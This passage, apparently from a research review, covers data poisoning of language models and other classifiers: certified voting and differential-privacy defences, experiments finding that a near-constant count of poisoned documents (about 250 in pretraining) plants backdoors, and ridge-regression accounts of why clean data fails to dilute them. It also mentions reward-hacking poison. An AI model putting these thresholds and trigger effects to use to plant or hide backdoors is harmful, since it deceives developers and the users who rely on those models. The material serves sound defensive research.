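*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) used voting to certify individual predictions, which means proving that no attack below a certain size could have changed them. The method assigns each training example to one group, using a fixed calculation that depends only on that example's content. The developer trains one model on each group and takes the models' most common answer. Inserting or deleting one example changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote.

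Suppose 1,200 models classify a handwritten digit, and 900 vote for 7, 200 for 1 and 100 for other digits. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from 7 to 1 and narrows the gap of 700 by two. After 349 such changes, 7 still wins by 551 votes to 549. One more produces a tie, which the method settles in favour of the smaller digit. The prediction is therefore certified against up to 349 insertions or deletions. Altering an existing example counts as both a deletion and an insertion, so it is certified against up to 174 alterations.

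The size of the training set doesn't enter this calculation, so the guarantee is a count. It can never exceed half the number of models. A developer can raise that ceiling by training more models, but each then learns from less data and makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs:

| Training data | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions that at least half of test images withstand |
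|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

On MNIST the method loses little accuracy and certifies most images against hundreds of changes. On CIFAR-10 it loses a lot of accuracy compared with ordinary networks of the time, which scored above 90%. With 1,000 models, each model had about 50 photographs to learn from and was right only 23% of the time.

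The guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change labels but not images, because every model can then learn from all the images and only the labels need to be split among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.02% and at least half of the test images were certified against 392 flipped labels. On the easy task of telling a 1 from a 7, a specialised version classified 95.5% of images correctly and certified all of those against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels (46%). This is close to the median's breakdown point.

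If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, voting is the best possible defence up to a constant factor, provided that each model uses the most data-efficient learner available. The practical way to tolerate more poison is then to find learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on artificially varied copies of the images. Their models reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10, and with between a quarter and a third as much on traffic signs. This let them split the data among more models, and the certified number of changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs at similar accuracy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) instead raises the certified numbers by using each example in several models.

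A vote can also protect against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificates extend to inputs with a trigger, assuming the trigger alone would not fool models trained on clean data.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended voting to language models, with guarantees that cover the data used after pretraining. Language is harder to certify than a single label, since a change in one token affects all the tokens after it. They therefore separated the guarantee that an attacker can't change the output at all from the guarantee that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. They certified an agent's choice of software tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models trained on preference judgements, they certified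 stretches of eight tokens against any change in the output. Voting also cut the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that, in use, many models have to process every request.

Some recent work seeks guarantees that rely less on worst-case assumptions about each vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) aims to find the exact number of label flips that a prediction can withstand, whereas earlier certificates gave only a lower bound. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) analyses the training process itself and covers attackers who change a few examples by any amount.

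### Guarantees from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the result of training. Developers use it mainly to stop a model from revealing personal data, but the same limit applies to poisoned examples. Take two training sets that differ in one example, and any possible outcome of training. The definition requires that

probability with one set ≤ e^ε × probability with the other set + δ

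Here ε and δ are privacy parameters, and this ε is unrelated to the ε that stands for Huber's share of bad data. Smaller values allow each example less influence. When δ is zero and m examples differ, the bound applies once per example, so the probability can rise by a factor of at most e^(mε). Most papers write this group-privacy bound as e^(kε).

Suppose ε is 0.1 and training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing some bad behaviour. Ten poisoned examples can raise the chance to at most 0.27%, because e¹ is about 2.7. Fifty can raise it to at most 15%. At 70, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the chance. For the same ε, these figures are the same whether there are a thousand training examples or a billion.

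A larger dataset makes a small ε easier to achieve. The usual training method, DP-SGD, picks a random batch of examples at each step, caps each one's influence and adds random noise to the update. If the dataset doubles and the batch size stays the same, each example is half as likely to be in any given batch, so the same noise hides its influence better.

The noise also makes the model less accurate. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) acknowledges this, and notes that its certificates for DP-SGD require the developer to train many models to estimate the probabilities involved. It certifies MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers against an attacker who adds or deletes training examples and makes a small change to the test image, as a backdoor attacker would.

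The certificates in Rose and Oprea's *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) depend on the number of bad examples and on how much the attacker can alter each training example, its label and the test input. A model may withstand many slightly altered examples but only a few that the attacker has rewritten completely, so a count of bad examples is incomplete without a limit on how much the attacker can alter each one.

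## How many poisoned documents does it take to plant a backdoor?

In the best-known experiment, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Other studies needed between 15 and 1,000 poisoned examples, because they used different models, behaviours and training methods. But in each study that varied the amount of clean data, the number needed barely rose as the dataset grew.

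### The 0.1% budget

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker 0.1% of the pretraining data, a figure they based on how much text an outsider might place there. Earlier researchers had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia before a developer copied it. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset that Zhang and colleagues drew on, so they calculated that an attacker could alter 0.27% of the dataset through Wikipedia alone.

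Researchers trained models of five sizes with four kinds of poison, then gave them the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Three effects survived this training: writing gibberish when triggered, repeating a private prompt when triggered, and favouring certain products or false facts. The fourth kind of poison, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after this training.

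To find the smallest share of gibberish poison that would work, the researchers reduced it tenfold at a time. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% was the lowest share that clearly worked. However, every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment didn't test whether a larger dataset would need more poison.

### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

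Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents fixed while the dataset grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, to vary the clean data without changing the model size. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset size, with datasets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each version with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

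The behaviour was gibberish after a trigger, and they measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_T)^(1/T)

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, once with the trigger and once without, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A text has a perplexity of 20 if every token in it had a probability of 1/20. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because text with that large an increase had visibly broken down.

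The attack failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents in the training data, but succeeded in every model with 250 or 500. In those models, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

The failed attacks help show that the poisoned share of the training data did not determine whether an attack succeeded. At the average document length, 100 documents made up about 0.0028% of the 6 billion tokens in the smallest dataset, and the attack failed. In the largest dataset, 250 documents made up 0.00016%, a share about 17 times smaller, and the attack succeeded. The same reversal occurred within a single model size. The 600-million-parameter model did not learn the backdoor from 100 documents in 6 billion tokens but did learn it from 250 documents in 24 billion, a share of about 0.0018%.

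The number of poisoned documents needed varied somewhat. According to Anthropic's published charts, when the data contained 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb in all four model sizes between 20% and 25% of the way through training, after they had read 100 to 125 of the documents. With 250 documents, the sizes differed more. The 2-billion-parameter model began to respond after about 45% of training, or roughly 110 poisoned documents, and the smallest model only after about 75%, or roughly 190. The smallest model also ended with a weaker effect than the others. The curves suggest that 100 documents failed because training ended at about the point where the backdoor would have started to form.

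### A language switch at different poison rates

Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved copies from many stages of training. This let the researchers resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point.

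They chose a language switch partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A model without safety training often continues harmful text anyway, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse.

Each run trained for 300 steps of 1,024 examples, and the poisoned share varied across runs from 0.1% to 5%, or roughly 300 to 15,000 poisoned examples out of 307,000. A run with a lower share trains on more clean text before it reaches a given number of poisoned examples. Even so, attack success rates were similar in runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, including when one run had trained on up to fifty times as much text as another.

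The amount of clean text the model saw before the poison made little difference either. Souly and colleagues took copies of the model saved 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into its original training and trained each on batches of pure poison. At the same learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, all three copies had a strong backdoor after four batches.

Those four batches contained about 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250. This may be partly because the examples were packed so closely together. In another set of runs, poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and a poisoned batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed with how often poisoned batches came, but it rose with the share of poisoned examples in each one.

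That is why they suspect that successive steps on poisoned data matter. If a backdoor took ten such steps, it would need about 1,000 poisoned examples at 10% of each batch and about 5,000 at 50%. The distinction would matter little in ordinary pretraining, where a few hundred poisoned documents scattered among tens of thousands of batches would rarely share a batch, so the number of poisoned documents would almost equal the number of poisoned steps.

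The backdoor weakened slowly when the model was then trained only on clean text. The speed depended on how the experimenters had mixed in the poison, even though every version started with a success rate near 100%. One version's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Having compared only three versions, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about which mixtures make a backdoor last longest.

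Clean training also made one backdoor more precise. After training on five fully poisoned batches, a model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon corrected most of these errors, while the response to the real trigger faded gradually.

Training aimed at the behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster than training on general clean text. The backdoor's success rate in Pythia fell almost to zero after 250 small steps on 2,000 examples, many of which taught the model to answer German questions in English.

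### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

In the pretraining experiments, large increases in data nearly always came with a larger model. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the amount of data without changing the model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found the same pattern in both as in pretraining.

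The clearest figures are for the language switch in GPT-3.5. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

The language test also avoids an ambiguity in the experiments on harmful requests, which always included as many refusals as poisoned examples. Every clean example in the language test was an English question with an English answer, so the hundredfold increase applied to the examples of normal behaviour as well as to the whole dataset. The threshold still barely moved. However, none of the clean examples contained the trigger, so none directly contradicted the backdoor.

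Souly and colleagues also searched for equations that fitted their results. For Llama, with N examples in the dataset and m of them poisoned, they found

success rate = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^m)

By this equation, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when N is 1,000 and about 34 when N is 100,000. The number needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of N, which is why the paper's title has "near-constant" instead of "constant". The paper warns that small changes in the data could have produced a different equation, so this one is a poor guide to datasets far outside the range tested.

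The training setup mattered much more than the size of the dataset. Raising GPT-3.5's learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. GPT-3.5 also needed more examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. The reason for this difference is unclear because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

The order of the data mattered too. Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through training. When all of it came at the start, later clean training eventually removed the backdoor. When all of it came at the end, 100 poisoned examples were enough but 20 were not, and the model needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for why the amount of clean data affected the threshold in that arrangement.

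### Varying poisoned and benign examples separately

The 161 fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall*, where no backdoor installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, provide a further test because they varied the poisoned and benign examples independently. Sorted by share, the runs came out as follows:

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs in which the backdoor installed |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
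| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

Overall, the table shows more success at higher shares of poisoned examples. This would happen even if only the count mattered, because the smallest benign set had 795 examples, so a share above 65% required at least 1,477 poisoned ones. *SilentCall* emphasises the dip in success at 35–45% as evidence that the share isn't what matters. Better evidence for the count is that 750 poisoned examples failed at a 49% share, while larger numbers sometimes succeeded at about half that share.

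The threshold is a range in which success becomes more likely but still depends heavily on chance. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, differing only in their random seed, had attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses, which measure how well a model fits its training data, were almost identical, so a developer who watched only the loss could not have told which runs had a working backdoor.

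The number of benign examples strongly affected whether installed backdoors stayed tied to their triggers. *SilentCall* counts a backdoor as tied to its trigger if it fires on no more than 2% of prompts without one. When there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors met this standard, but only 7 of 27 did when there were fewer. The typical installed backdoor fired on 94% of ordinary prompts with the smallest benign set, which would make it easy to notice, and on 0.3% with the largest.

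In these experiments, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the model learned the behaviour. Whether the model showed that behaviour only when the trigger was present depended largely on the ratio of poisoned to benign examples. A developer who adds benign data may not prevent the backdoor and may even make it harder to find.

Every run went through its data twice, so runs with more benign examples also trained for more steps. This weakens the comparison, because the extra steps might help a model learn the backdoor and mask some of the diluting effect of the benign data.

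### Why the thresholds differ between studies

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reported a much lower threshold. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. Lelle trained adapters to sort prompts into harmless ones and attempts to hijack a model, and used poisoned examples to make them label any attempt containing a trigger as harmless. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's average success rate was 31% with 15 poisoned examples, 56% with 19 and 92% with 23.

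A 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer examples, reaching 96% with 15. The adapter's capacity and the trigger also mattered. With 25 poisoned examples, an adapter of standard rank (a measure of its capacity) reached 100%, while one of half that rank reached 53%. A longer trigger made of common words reached 79%.

Lelle used the same 546 clean examples throughout, so these results do not show whether the count or the share of poisoned examples was responsible. Repetition may also help explain the low numbers. The adapter trained for 200 steps of 16 examples on a dataset of fewer than 600, so it trained on each example five or six times. Twenty-three poisoned examples gave it about 130 exposures to the backdoor, whereas each model that Souly and colleagues pretrained was trained on each poisoned document once.

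Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, varied the size of the dataset. They fine-tuned models to reply with a single word of agreement when a harmful request contained a trigger. About 50 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They included as many refusals as poisoned examples, so their result is ambiguous in the same way as the harmful-request tests by Souly and colleagues.

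| Study | Model and training | Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned items needed | Clean or total data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion parameters, pretraining | Gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning | Answers in German | 50–90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| Tan and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning | One word of agreement | About 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 examples |
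| Lelle | 1.5 billion parameters, adapter | Attack labelled harmless | About 23 | 546 examples |
| Lelle | 7 billion parameters, adapter | Attack labelled harmless | About 15 | 546 examples |
| *SilentCall* | 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning | Hidden tool command | At least 750, often 1,000 or more | 795 to 3,181 benign examples |

The studies also define success differently, so only large differences between the rows matter much. "Constant" here means that the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same as N grows, while the behaviour and the training recipe stay fixed. It does not mean that 250 documents are enough for every model or behaviour, or that 249 are safe.

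Attack success also depends on which examples are poisoned. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice, keeping the model, clean data, trigger, behaviour and number of poisoned examples the same. Across three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments use randomly chosen examples, so an attacker who chooses well might need fewer than the published thresholds suggest.

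### Larger models and harder behaviours

The results from Souly and colleagues make it implausible that the number of poisoned documents needed grows in proportion to N over the range they tested. The number could still rise slowly, or follow a different pattern on the far larger datasets that developers now use.

Two effects may also have cancelled out in these experiments. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which would help the attacker, while more clean data might weaken the poison. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and data grow together. Souly and colleagues varied them separately in pretraining only for their two smaller models, and only over a fourfold range of data, up to twice the Chinchilla amount. Recent open models have trained on about twenty times that amount for their size. If the two effects do cancel, a small model trained on an enormous dataset could need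 more poison than these experiments suggest. The fine-tuning results are evidence against a large effect of this kind, but fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal.

Harder behaviours may need far more poisoned data. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one million poisoned tokens left a lasting gibberish backdoor, but 100 million did not leave a lasting one that bypassed safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

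Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining and did not put those models through realistic chatbot training. They also placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data, whereas a developer would normally filter web text first. Zhang and colleagues think a perplexity filter might catch gibberish, but poison written in ordinary English would probably pass. 250 is therefore the number of poisoned documents that reached the model, and an attacker might have to publish many more to get that many past the filter.

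## Why does adding clean data not dilute a backdoor?

Clean data weaken a wrong association when they contradict it, as correctly labelled images of 7s contradict a mislabelled one. A clean document without the trigger doesn't contradict a poisoned document that contains it. A model can fit every document in the training set by continuing ordinary text normally and writing gibberish after the trigger. In the terms of the Lethal Dose Conjecture, ordinary text adds almost no relevant clean data for a triggered prompt.

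But training favours small weights, and this pressure can weaken a behaviour that few examples support. How the pressure scales with the size of the dataset can affect whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their proportion.

### A regression with two weights

A ridge regression with two inputs illustrates both effects, though it is far simpler than a language model. Ridge regression chooses weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. One input marks the task (the kind of request in the training data) and the other marks the trigger. The target is 1 for the attacker's behaviour and 0 for normal behaviour.

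| Examples | Task | Trigger | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| m poisoned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n clean | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If t is the weight on the task and w the weight on the trigger, the model predicts t + w for a poisoned example and t for a clean one. With a penalty of strength λ, training minimises

m(1 − t − w)² + nt² + λ(t² + w²)

The clean examples contribute only the middle term, which doesn't contain w. Setting the derivatives with respect to t and w to zero gives

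m(1 − t − w) = (n + λ)t and m(1 − t − w) = λw

It follows that t = λw/(n + λ), and substituting this into the second equation gives

w = m / (λ + m(n + 2λ)/(n + λ))

With 250 poisoned examples, λ = 10 and no clean data, w is 0.49, because the task and the trigger always occur together and the penalty gives them equal weight. Adding a million clean examples raises w to 0.96. The task now usually occurs without the bad behaviour, so t falls towards zero and only the trigger can explain the poisoned examples.

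The prediction for a triggered request of the trained kind, t + w, falls only from 0.98 to 0.96. Without the trigger, the prediction falls from 0.49 to almost zero, which makes the backdoor harder to notice. Benign examples similarly kept backdoors tied to their triggers in *SilentCall*. The prediction for the trigger in a different kind of request is w alone, and it nearly doubles.

### A penalty that grows with the dataset

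When n is large, w is close to m/(m + λ), which doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The trigger's weight reaches one half when the number of poisoned examples equals λ.

This calculation adds up the errors over all examples. Suppose instead that the learner averages them over all N examples and applies a fixed penalty of 0.001. Multiplying everything by N shows that this is the same problem with λ = 0.001N, so that for large n

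w ≈ m/(m + 0.001N) = (m/N) / (m/N + 0.001)

Now only the share matters, and the weight reaches one half when 0.1% of the data are poisoned. With 250 poisoned examples, the two versions give these trigger weights:

| Clean examples | Summed errors, λ = 10 | Averaged errors, penalty 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
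| 10,000,000 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

With the same data, the backdoor's strength therefore depends on the number of poisoned examples in the left column and, once the dataset is large, on their proportion in the right column. No clean example contradicts the trigger in either column. The backdoor fades in the last rows on the right because the 250 poisoned examples contribute too little to the average error to keep the penalty from shrinking the weight.

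### Weight decay in language-model training

Developers usually train language models with an optimizer such as AdamW, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This shrinking, called weight decay, acts as the penalty and continues whether or not a batch contains the trigger.

*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) showed that the weights AdamW produces are a moving average of recent updates. The average covers about the last 1/(learning rate × weight decay) steps, which is 20,000 steps for a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly over a run of 40,000 steps. The last 20,000 steps include about 125 of them. If the run is ten times longer and the settings stay the same, the last 20,000 steps include only 12 or 13, so the backdoor depends on the proportion of poisoned documents.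 If the developer also cuts the weight decay tenfold, the average covers 200,000 steps and again includes about 125, so the backdoor depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents.

The best settings seem to lie closer to the second case. Wang and Aitchison found that the best weight decay fell roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset, in image classifiers and in a language model with 124 million parameters. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that see each document once, and found that the best reach, as a fraction of the run, fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule fixes the number of tokens per parameter, so the fraction stays constant and the moving average implies that an attacker needs a fixed number of documents. If a developer instead trains the same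 model on four times as much text, the best fraction should halve. An attacker would then need about twice as many documents to keep the same number within reach, which is neither a fixed count nor a fixed share.

Developers may not use the best settings. Bergsma and colleagues describe a weight decay of 0.1 as standard practice, but weight decay alone doesn't determine how far back the moving average reaches, because the learning rate and batch size also affect it and usually change with scale. They also acknowledge that the moving average is a simplification, since each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. For example, if a backdoor has faded, the next poisoned document causes a larger error and a stronger correction.

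There is some direct evidence that training can erode what a model learns from rare data. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024), stronger weight decay greatly increased a model's errors on infrequent tokens and barely affected its errors on frequent ones. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) describes how frequency can matter even without weight decay. Optimizers such as Adam divide each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes. That estimate is largest just after a rare token appears, so the optimizer shrinks the one large update that raises the token's probability more than it shrinks the many small updates that lower it afterwards. In a simplified model where a token appears at regular intervals, a token whose intervals are ten times as long as the optimizer's memory ends up with about 3% of the probability it should have.

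Kar's mechanism concerns tokens that the model predicts. Every example that lacks such a token pushes the token's probability down, but an example without a trigger does not directly push down the trigger's weight. The mechanism therefore may not carry over to backdoors, but it illustrates that real optimizers can respond to rarity in ways that ridge regression leaves out.

The near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues found match the pattern in the left-hand column of the table, but their backdoors faded slowly under continued clean training, which suggests that some erosion occurs. Their results don't establish why the erosion was too weak to matter. The runs may have been too short, the settings may have scaled in a way that limited it, or larger models may have learned the backdoor faster. A cleaner test would enlarge the dataset in two sets of runs, one with weight decay held fixed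 and the other with it reduced in proportion, and compare how much poison each set needed.

### When one poisoned example is enough

For some simple models, the number of poisoned examples needed is one. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for an attacker who has never seen the individual training examples. Their linear classifier has a weight vector f and minimises

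½ × (length of f)² + C × (sum of the errors on all examples)

where C sets how much errors matter relative to the penalty. The errors are summed, as in the left-hand column of the table.

The simplest case is a direction in which every clean example has the value zero, such as a pixel that is black in every clean image. The clean examples' errors then don't affect the weight in that direction, so the poisoned example only has to overcome the penalty. It succeeds if its size exceeds 1/√C, however many clean examples there are. The poisoned classifier makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as one trained without the poison, so testing on clean inputs can't reveal the backdoor. If the learner averaged the errors instead of summing them, C would in effect be divided by N, and the required size would grow as √N.

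Many datasets have no unused direction, or none that the attacker knows. The proof then uses a random direction, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to every clean example. Each clean example can still push slightly against the poison, and the theorem allows for the worst case in which all of them do. If R is the size of the largest clean example and τ is a limit on how closely any of them aligns with the poison, the poisoned example must have a size greater than

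½ × (NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/C))

With R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.01, the size of the one poisoned example is about 10 for 1,000 clean examples and about 1,000 for 100,000. The attack still uses only one example, but its size grows almost in proportion to the dataset. If a developer limited the size of inputs, the guarantee could therefore stop applying to the attack, though the attack might still work.

In practice, much smaller poisoned examples were enough. Peinemann and colleagues tested seven datasets with about 1,000 to 50,000 training examples. On three of them, the poisoned example was no larger than the largest clean one. In the classification tests, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to every triggered input. However, the trigger could be conspicuous. On CIFAR-10, it was about four times the size of the largest clean image.

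The attacker must know the dataset's size, a limit on the size of inputs, the range of the model's outputs, and the learning algorithm and its settings. For models that predict a number instead of a class, the attacker must also be able to query the trained model. The theorem extends to ReLU networks, whose layers replace negative values with zero, if the attacker also knows how quickly the output can change near the poisoned example. However, the proof requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values, so it doesn't cover language models. Peinemann and colleagues say they don't address whether a developer could detect the poisoned example.

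Earlier theory had tied a backdoor attack's success to the poisoned share of the data, ρ. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on a model's error on triggered inputs. The bound's main term is the model's average error divided by ρ. If the average error is 0.1% and 1% of the data are poisoned, the error on the poisoned part can't exceed 10%, even if all the errors fall there. If only 0.1% are poisoned, the error there could be 100%. With one poisoned example among N, the main term is N times the average error, which usually makes the bound useless.

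If the upper bound is useless, a model with low average error could ignore the poison, but the attack could still succeed. Wang and colleagues also proved that an unused direction makes an attack succeed when the poisoned share is fixed and the dataset is large enough. They left open what happens as the share approaches zero. According to Peinemann and colleagues, Manoj and Blum had already proved in 2021 that backdooring some linear classifiers takes a number of poisoned examples that doesn't depend on N. But that number grows with the number of input dimensions and with the accuracy the attacker wants, so it can be very large.

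### Backdoors that need clean data

In the regression, adding clean data raises the trigger's weight from about half to nearly one. Clarke and colleagues found real models in which the trigger had no effect until clean data were added, and called this homeopathic learning. In their experiment with number lists, they used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding 100,000 clean lists to 5,000 poisoned ones raised the rate of German answers from zero to 72.0% when the prompt mentioned Michael, the trigger name. The rate stayed at zero for prompts with other names or no name.

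A larger dataset also means more training steps, so they trained the model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. It still gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4.0% German answers. They ran these controls only for the largest mixture. A single pass over 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists gave 84.0% German answers, so repetition wasn't necessary.

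With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when none or all of them were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. In a second set of runs with newly generated data, the rate was only 36.7% at that share and peaked when 35% of the lists were poisoned, so the location and height of the peak are uncertain. The share alone doesn't predict the outcome, because the same share could produce many German answers in a large dataset and none in a small one.

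The effect also appeared in three quite different settings:

- **Bird names.** The poison was 600 requests from Michael for a bird species, answered with names that went out of use after the nineteenth century. Alone, it made Qwen3-8B answer unrelated questions from Michael in the manner of that century 8.1% of the time. With 20,000 clean requests from other names, answered with bird names still in use, the rate was 71.9%. A language model judged the answers, and a check by hand of a related set of runs found that it was too lenient: only 55.5% of the answers it had counted showed a coherent nineteenth-century persona.
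- **Reward hacking.** The poison showed a model gaming the criteria for simple tasks, under an instruction that openly asked it to do so. Developers add such instructions, called inoculation prompts, to stop the behaviour from spreading to ordinary use. After training on the poison alone, 6.7% of answers under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were ordinary answers, the rate was 15.7%, while under a normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%.
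- **Handwritten digits.** The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled 7. An image classifier trained on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 called 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s a 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

All runs in the reward-hacking and digit experiments used the same number of training steps, so extra steps can't explain those results. The digit results also closely match the regression. Patched images of 0 to 4, the kind in the poison, were almost always classified as 7 with or without the clean images. The clean images mainly changed whether the patch worked on other digits, just as adding clean data to the regression raises w but barely changes t + w.

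The effect depended on a trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the number lists, German answers disappeared in all nine settings, including some where the rate had exceeded 90%. The effect also depended on what the clean data contained. General instruction data alone had no effect. Replacing half of the clean lists with it lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instruction data still raised the misaligned rate to 9.7%, but mathematics problems did not raise it.

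Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a more general version of the ridge regression:

w = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + qn))

Here a and c are the strengths of the penalty on the task and the trigger, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that exactly matches the task. The formula reduces to the one above when a = c = λ and q = 1. They assume that a name is a much weaker feature than the task, which makes c much larger than a. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the trigger's weight is 0.03 when the model is trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. Because of the term c/m, no amount of clean data can compensate for too few poisoned examples.

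Measurements inside the models support this account. After training on poisoned lists alone, a model's internal state shifted slightly towards the state that an instruction to speak German produces, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. After training on the mixture, the shift was about six times as large for prompts with Michael and nearly absent for prompts with other names.

The regression fails in other ways. It predicts that poison alone has almost no effect, however much there is, yet a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. It also leaves out the optimizer, although Gemma never answered in German when Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent. And the number-list experiments used no weight decay, so the regression's penalty must represent some other tendency of training to keep a model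 close to its starting point.

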